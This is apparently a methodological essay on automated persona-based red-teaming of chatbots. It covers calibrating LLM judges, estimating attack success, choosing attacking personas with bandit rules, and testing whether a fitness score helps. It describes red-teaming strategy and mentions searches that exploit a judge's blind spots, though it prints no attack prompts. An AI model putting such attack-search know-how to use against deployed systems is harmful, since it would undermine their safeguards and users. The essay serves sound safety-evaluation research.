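With 30 rated personas, the essay results favour correcting the model's ratings by subtracting their average difference from the human ones. With 100, it may be worth rescaling them too. Isotonic regression, a common alternative, fits the best curve that never goes down, so a higher raw score can't become a lower corrected one. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct three model judges with 300 scores from an expert panel. The judges had been too strict, so the correction raised their scores. This removed the average error but squeezed the scores together, because the maximum was still 5.

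Isotonic regression can also give several neighbouring scores the same value. In PersonaTeaming that would create ties, which the candidate persona wins. It would be better to use the corrected scores for a cut-off and the raw scores for comparing two personas.

The correction should be tested on seed prompts that weren't used to fit it, because personas for the same prompt have much in common. It may also fail on a new kind of persona. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend checking each new setting with a few trusted labels to see whether the average remaining error is close to zero. In their experiment, a correction fitted to one chatbot's answers worked for three similar chatbots but was off by 0.31 for a fourth that had been instructed to be unhelpful. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests the statistical method but doesn't show that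 the corrected ratings agree with human judgement.

For personas, the obvious groups to check separately are experts and everyday users. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 30 personas from each group are enough to detect an average error of about 0.1.

The developer should keep a fixed set of personas and, whenever the judge model changes, have the old and new versions score all of them. In the essay audit, rescoring 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five version changes, while the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100. If the old version may become unavailable, the developer has to save its scores in advance. The developer needs new human ratings only if the scores have changed.

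### Whom to ask, and what to do when they disagree

Experienced red-teamers can judge whether a persona is likely to expose a fault, but they may not know whether it resembles real people. When the stakes are high, Deng and colleagues recommend that someone with standing in the community a persona depicts review it or, ideally, help write it. They also recommend regularly checking the whole collection of personas for groups that are missing or badly portrayed.

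Members of a targeted group may notice harms that others miss. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, cite earlier research in which members of the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, who are stereotyped as less able than people from universities in Seoul. Participants used their experience of discrimination to devise tests for bias. Many found the work empowering, but it also caused stress and made some think worse of their own group.

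The researchers warned applicants about the content in advance. They excluded seven whose answers suggested symptoms of trauma and gave them information about counselling. Persona raters should get a similar warning, fair pay and the freedom to stop, because reading fifty caricatures of one's own community is unpleasant, even if it is probably easier than provoking insults from a chatbot.

Some disagreements come from an unclear question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. In the railway chatbot example, one rater might give the grandmother persona 0.8 because her rambling messages will confuse the chatbot, and another might give it 0.3 because no grandmother writes like that. The average, 0.55, represents neither opinion. If raters scored attack success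 and realism separately, both could be correct.

Other disagreements remain even when the question is clear. In *STAR*, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. When the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. If the conversation concerned a particular demographic group, all three raters belonged to it. The researchers kept all three ratings because a majority vote can discard the rating of the only person who recognised a slur.

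A developer can do the same with personas and record the spread of ratings as well as the average. A persona that one well-informed rater finds promising and three don't may still be worth trying on the target, since a trial takes little effort.

### How many of the personas that pass are useful

Suppose red-teamers would call 30% of generated personas useful. A developer sets a cut-off, and the judge passes 90% of the useful personas and 50% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 personas, the results would be:

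| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Useful | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Useless | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 620 of the 1,000 personas, but only 270 of those, or 44%, are useful. It passes 90% of the useful personas, but useless ones are so much more common that they still make up most of those that pass.

Someone who saw only the pass rate might conclude that 62% of the personas were useful. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true share:

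true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of useful personas that pass (0.9), and specificity is the share of useless ones that fail (0.5). The first section's formula for a measured attack success rate, solved for the true rate, gives (0.62 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.4, or 30%.

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from personas that people have labelled, and errors in these estimates distort the corrected share more when the judge is poor. If the estimated specificity were 0.45 instead of 0.50, the corrected share would be 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates.

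The correction gives the number of useful personas without identifying which ones are useful. A developer could use it to check whether a new generator writes better personas than the old one, but it can't improve PersonaTeaming's choice between two personas.

### Combining a few human labels with many model scores

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to estimate the same share. It takes the judge's average over a large collection and subtracts the judge's average error on a small sample that people have labelled:

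estimate = judge's average on the large collection − average of (judge − human) on the labelled sample.

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 1,000 personas. In a separate random sample of 200, it passes 63%, while red-teamers call 31% useful. The judge therefore overestimates by 32 points on average, so the estimated share of useful personas among the 1,000 is 62% minus 32 points, or 30%. The method also works with scores from 0 to 1, and doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

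A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts say little about the human labels:

estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's average on the large collection − judge's average on the labelled sample).

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the same as the ordinary method's. The developer chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, if people label a random selection, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the 1978 correction in large samples.

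The gain from either depends on the judge. The table shows the approximate margin of error (95% confidence), in percentage points, from applying their formulas to 200 labelled personas and 1,000 rated only by the judge, with a true share of 30%.

| Method | Judge passes 90% of useful and 50% of useless | Judge passes 95% of useful and 5% of useless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
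| 1978 correction | ±17.3 | ±4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.9 | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | ±6.0 | ±3.7 |

With the weak judge from the cut-off example, a developer might as well use only the 200 human labels, because adding the other 1,000 ratings barely improves the estimate even with PPI++. The extra ratings are worth using if they come from the accurate judge. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for the 1978 correction to beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

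An advantage of the 1978 correction is that it still works when the share of useful personas changes. Suppose the developer labels only expert personas and then estimates the share for everyday users, of whom 10% are useful. If the judge passes 90% of useful personas and 50% of the others in both groups, it will pass 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54%, of the everyday users. The 1978 correction gives (0.54 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4, which is the correct 10%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the average error of 32 points measured on the expert personas and gives 22%.

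But the judge may well make different mistakes on everyday users than on experts, since its scoring prompt rewards expertise in both. Suppose 35% of everyday users are useful, and the judge passes 70% of the useful ones and 40% of the useless ones. Its pass rate will be 50.5%. If the 1978 correction is then applied with the sensitivity and specificity measured on experts, it gives an estimate of about 1% useful, even though everyday users are slightly more likely to be useful than experts.

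Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case of this kind. A judge marked two models' answers to biology questions, and its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model and 1.38 for the other, where 1 is no better than guessing. Using the same correction for two models on these questions could give a confident result that ranked the worse model higher. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each group before sharing a correction between them. For personas, the developer would first label some experts and some everyday users. If the judge's errors are similar for both types, the developer can use one correction for both in later estimates with the same judge.

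Both methods also depend on how the developer chooses which personas people label. The formulas above assume a random sample, so a sample with extra low scorers needs weights. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier labels. A developer who uses the first 50 labels to decide which personas to label more would need one of the newer versions designed for adaptive sampling.

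## How much a noisy filter gains, and selecting by attack results

Whether selecting personas by score uncovers more faults depends on how closely the scores follow attack success and how much the personas differ in effectiveness. Even perfectly accurate scores would not help if every persona worked equally well.

### The gain from picking the higher score

Suppose personas' true success rates for a seed prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with those rates. A persona that scores *z* standard deviations above average will then, on average, have a success rate ρσ*z* above the mean. The higher of two random draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. If there are no ties, picking the higher-scored of two personas therefore beats picking at random by

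gain = ρσ/√π ≈ 0.56ρσ.

For the best of ten personas, 0.56 becomes 1.54. If σ is 5 percentage points, the gains in ASR are:

| Correlation ρ | Better of two | Best of ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.85 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.6 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 (perfect judge) | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |

Nobody has published σ or ρ for generated personas. The ASRs of the four handwritten personas had a standard deviation of 7 points on GPT-4o, but those personas included both experts and everyday users. If σ were 15 points, every gain in the table would triple.

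The formula implies that a judge captures a share ρ of the gain available to a perfect one. Landesberg tested something close to this by having five judges pick the best of four chatbot answers to about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
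| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The two columns agree well. However, in a pilot with just 24 prompts, where one model wrote all four answers, the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain, although its correlation across all prompts was 0.70. The pilot was small, but it resembles PersonaTeaming, where one model also writes the candidates.

The formula compares the filter with random choice. In PersonaTeaming the more important comparison is with accepting every candidate, because candidates written for the current seed prompt are probably better on average than leftover personas. If candidates are better by δ on average, the most a filter can add to constant acceptance is

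*s*φ(δ/*s*) − δΦ(−δ/*s*), with *s* = √2ρσ,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With ρ = 0.3 and σ = 5 points, the filter adds at most 0.2 points if candidates are 2 points better, and less than 0.01 if they are 5 points better. In the second case, the judge would almost never have good reason to reject a candidate.

Writing a persona takes one model call. If each of ten mutations then takes three calls (one to write it, one to the target and one to label the response), an iteration takes 31 calls without the filter and 33 with it, an increase of 6%. At an ASR of 20%, a gain of 0.85 points is 4% more successes, so a developer might do as well by using the extra calls for more mutations. However, scoring calls return only a number and probably cost less than the others.

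### Ties and lucky winners

Ties reduce the gain, because a tied score gives no reason to prefer either persona. If ties were unrelated to how far apart the personas are, a tie rate *T* would multiply the gain by 1 − *T*. But ties should mostly occur between personas that the judge finds similar, where the choice matters least. With GPT-5's tie rate of 66.5% on chatbot answers, the 0.85-point gain would fall to 0.28 points if ties were random, and to 0.53 points if only the closest pairs tied.

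Direct comparison can recover some of this loss. Landesberg found that it raised GPT-5's share of the possible gain from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs of answers, though about 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated both figures. The advantage disappeared in a test that compared all four answers to each prompt and counted the cost of every call.

The highest-scored persona's score will tend to overstate how well it performs. The best-scored of ten personas averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean score, but with ρ = 0.3 its success rate averages only 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who took the score at face value would expect to gain 7.7 points of ASR but would gain 2.3 on average.

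The measured success rate of the best-performing persona also tends to be too high. Suppose ten personas have true success rates averaging 20%, with σ again at 5 points, and a developer tries ten mutations of each. The best performer will typically succeed about 40% of the time in the trial, but its true rate will average only about 23%.

A search that keeps its winners can fill up with such lucky results. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured this with simulated robots, on tasks where the same controller could perform differently each time. They ran MAP-Elites, the standard algorithm for keeping the best solution in each cell of a grid, then retested each survivor 512 times. On a walking task, a version that generated every controller at random produced a better collection than the version that built on earlier winners.

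Retesting the robot controllers already in the grid gave the best results on the hardest task. Testing each new controller several times before adding it worked less well, apparently because this excluded unreliable early controllers that could have led to better ones. The result may not carry over to personas, but it suggests admitting new personas freely and retesting the ones that seem best.

### How selection reduces variety

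A judge that repeatedly favours one kind of persona also narrows the search. Suppose a fifth of all candidates are lawyers, and the judge's scores are random except that lawyers get a bonus of one standard deviation. A lawyer is then chosen 28% of the time if the system picks from two new personas, and 50% if it picks from ten. In PersonaTeaming, the chosen persona probably stays for the next comparison, so the bias accumulates. If current personas and candidates were otherwise equal, a lawyer would be in use 44% of the time.

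Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, use a measure that could track this loss, the effective count:

*N* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of solutions of kind *i*. Five equally common kinds of persona give an effective count of 5. If lawyers take 44% and four other kinds share the rest equally, it falls to 4.3. If lawyers take 80%, it falls to 2.2, although all five kinds are still present.

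Ran and colleagues looked for this narrowing in systems where a language model proposes solutions, sees their measured results and tries again. The tasks were designing molecules, choosing points to monitor in a network and speeding up programs for graphics chips. In 78% of 161 runs, they found evidence that the search had got stuck on a few design ideas while better solutions existed. The search often looked varied because the individual solutions kept changing. Using higher temperatures, several models or web search helped little. Their cut-offs for calling a run stuck are partly a matter of judgement, and none of the tasks involved red-teaming.

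A quality-diversity grid preserves variety only along its own axes. RainbowPlus's axes are risk category and attack style, so PersonaTeaming could fill every cell using the same kind of persona. Its main diversity score might not detect this, because it measures shared words. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) shows that, after light rewording, two mathematical solutions that used the same approach looked further apart on such measures than two that used different approaches.

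### When a search optimises an imperfect score

Choosing between two personas puts little optimisation pressure on a score. A system that generated hundreds of personas, or showed high scorers to the generator as examples, would apply much more, and would increasingly find personas that score well for reasons unrelated to attack success. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser moves towards the region where the judge and the real task disagree, because high scores are easiest to get there.

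*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* describes training a small model to solve mathematics problems, with a reward for using approaches that a judge model considered different. During training, diversity fell by 18% according to that judge but by 38% according to a second judge not used in training. Models trained with this reward used fewer distinct approaches than a model trained only to be correct. They seem to have learned what the first judge counted as different.

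A search can have the same problem even when no model is trained. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a grid search for varied stories and opinion pieces, with a language model scoring their quality. The model's scores mostly agreed with human ratings, but less so for texts it scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspected that the search had found phrasings that raised the model's scores but not human ratings.

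That study also shows that a quality filter may add little. Keeping only the 100 highest-scored texts as examples for the next round did not clearly beat sampling from a fixed prompt. The grid search did much better by the model's own scores, but in human ratings that combined quality and variety, it beat the fixed prompt by only 0.772 to 0.767.

Better instructions for the judge may not remove the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* revised a code-quality judge over six rounds and compared it with expert labels for 54 software projects. Stricter definitions and rules didn't overcome the judge's errors, but making it write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points. That gain equals only five projects, so luck could explain much of it. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), however, reports that a judge can guide a search steadily if it checks a list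 of specific requirements. For personas, this would mean asking several narrow questions instead of whether a persona is "suitable".

### Selecting by results

The alternative is to try several personas on the target and gradually shift effort towards those that succeed most often. Some effort must still go to the others, because a good persona can fail in its first few attempts. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

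A common rule, the upper confidence bound, picks the persona with the highest value of

successes/*nᵢ* + √(2 ln *N* / *nᵢ*),

where *nᵢ* is the number of tries with persona *i* and *N* is the total number of tries. The second term is a bonus for personas that have had few tries. In the railway chatbot example, suppose the ticket inspector has succeeded in 8 of 80 tries and the grandmother in 4 of 20. The inspector's value is 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44 and the grandmother's is 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.88, so the tester tries the grandmother next.

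Some red-teaming systems already choose attack methods like this. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an entry in a red-teaming competition, considered both this rule and taking each strategy in turn. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) records each attack's success rate and cost, and a language model uses that record to choose the next attack. A persona judge could use the same kind of record, which PersonaTeaming's judge lacks. Other persona-conditioned systems of 2026 run a separate search for each persona instead of choosing one, as Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) do in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, but this takes more queries to the target.

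Selecting personas by attack results can converge on one trick, so the tester should reward new kinds of failure rather than every successful attack. It can also miss rare failures. A persona that exposes a serious fault in 1% of tries has about a 90% chance of exposing none in ten tries.

A high ASR may be the wrong goal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models can't help tell them apart. For a developer checking whether a new version of the chatbot is safer, a persona that succeeds on 90% of tries against an unsafe version and 10% against a safe one is far more informative than one that succeeds on 90% and 85%.

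### How many mutations it takes

On GPT-4o, the historical revisionist had an ASR of 0.28 and the political strategist 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent prompts for each persona. With *p*₁ = 0.28 and *p*₂ = 0.18, that is about 274 each. If the ten mutations of each seed prompt have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the tester needs 274 × (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 770.

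Ten mutations give little evidence of which of two personas is better. With ten independent tries each, the better persona would have more successes 61% of the time, the two would tie 18% of the time, and the worse one would have more 21% of the time. *RedTWIZ* reports similarly small counts. One strategy succeeded in 4 of 7 tries in one set of results and 30 of 36 in another, but the 95% confidence interval for the first success rate runs from about 25% to 84%.

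Bandit rules also need many tries. After 2,000 tries in total, the bonus in the upper confidence bound falls to 0.1 only for a persona that has had about 1,500 of them. With ten personas, the rule would still be spreading its tries fairly evenly at that point. Less cautious rules start favoring particular personas sooner but make more mistakes. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose among attack styles, beat a rival system when it had enough queries to identify the best style.

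The same arithmetic allows a comparison between trials and fitness scores. The correlation between a persona's ASR in *m* tries and its true success rate is

σ / √(σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).

With *p* = 20% and σ = 5 points, the success rate over ten tries has a correlation of 0.37 with a persona's true success rate. A fitness score with ρ = 0.3 would therefore be about as informative as six tries, and one with ρ = 0.6 about as informative as 35. Since a score takes only one call, even a weak one could be useful if its correlation with success were known.

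### Pooling results and starting guesses

PersonaTeaming generates a new persona for nearly every seed prompt, and few personas would therefore get hundreds of tries. A developer can instead pool results from similar personas. Twenty customer-service personas with ten mutations each provide 200 tries, so the standard error of the group's ASR is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 13 for one persona with ten tries.

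*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) used a related idea for robots, estimating a solution's performance from similar ones the search had already found. In Flageat and Cully's 2023 comparison, this method was among the best on three of four tasks but performed poorly on the hardest. Pooling works badly if the personas in a group are less alike than their descriptions suggest, and it can hide an unusual persona that does much better than its group.

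A compromise is to start each persona at the group's average and let its own results gradually take over. If personas average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the group average should count for as much as 63 tries:

estimate = (12.6 + successes) / (63 + tries).

A persona with 4 successes in 10 tries then gets an estimate of 23% instead of 40%.

The fitness score can set the starting guess for a persona's success rate. With ρ = 0.3, a persona that scores one standard deviation above average would start at 21.5% instead of 20%. If it then succeeds in 30 of 100 tries, its estimate is 26.4%, compared with 26.1% without the score. The score influences which personas get early tries, but a wrong score does little harm because the target's responses soon outweigh it.

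### What practitioners did by hand

Human testers also adjust their methods after seeing results. Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners work first without help, then with risk categories and attack styles, and finally for about 30 minutes with personas they wrote themselves. In the persona session, participants who made more edits to the mutated prompts had more successful attacks (r = .79, 95% confidence interval .35 to .94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer successful attacks (r = −.68, interval −.91 to −.14). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. The participant who wrote the most personas made three edits and had no successes.

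Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is more productive than writing more personas. That is plausible, but each edit is also another attempt, so people who edit more would have more successes even if every edit had the same chance of working. The negative correlation could arise because time spent writing personas leaves less for editing, or because people write a new persona when the last one fails.

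The sample was also small, and everyone did the sessions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the persona session. Deng and colleagues present the correlations as hypotheses to test in a larger study. If the pattern holds, a developer might gain more from revising prompts based on the target's responses than from choosing personas more carefully.

### Designing the missing test

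A test of the fitness score itself, which neither PersonaTeaming paper reports, would apply four filters to the same candidates:

| Filter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Score | Keep the persona with the higher fitness score, with PersonaTeaming's tie rule |
| Random | Accept candidates by chance, at the same overall rate as the score filter |
| Constant | Accept every candidate |
| Reversed | Keep the persona with the lower score |

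The score and random filters must have the same acceptance rate. If the score filter accepted 90% of candidates and the random one accepted 50%, the score filter could do better just because new personas suit the prompt better than old ones. Comparing the score filter with the reversed filter makes a small effect easier to detect. If the two personas are equally good on average and the score filter gains 0.85 points over random choice, the reversed filter loses 0.85, so the two filters differ by 1.7 points.

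The developer can take the pairs of personas from the log of an ordinary run and try both members of each pair on the target, with ten mutations each. Those results show how all four filters would have done, since each filter picks one persona from the pair. With a base ASR of 20% and σ = 5 points, detecting a score with ρ = 0.3 would take about 1,000 pairs, or 20,000 mutations, and detecting one with ρ = 0.6 about 250 pairs. A test with 200 pairs, the length of PersonaTeaming's 2025 runs, could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.67 or more.

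Measuring variety requires separate full runs, because each choice affects which persona enters the next contest. The developer should repeat each run several times with the same candidates, seed prompts and target, then compare both the effective count of persona types and the wording of the prompts. A judge that took no part in the selection should assign the types.

All four filters also need the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the labelling model's errors separately for each attack method, or here for each filter. They warn that researchers often can't correct such problems later without detailed logs, so the developer should save every score, response and label.

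To account for the calls used in scoring, the developer can give every filter the same total budget and let the random and constant filters use the scoring calls they save for extra mutations. If constant acceptance then finds as many distinct faults as the score filter, the developer can drop the ratings. If the score filter beats the random one but not constant acceptance, the scores contain some information, but it doesn't improve results in this kind of contest. The scores might still help to choose among several new candidates for the same prompt.
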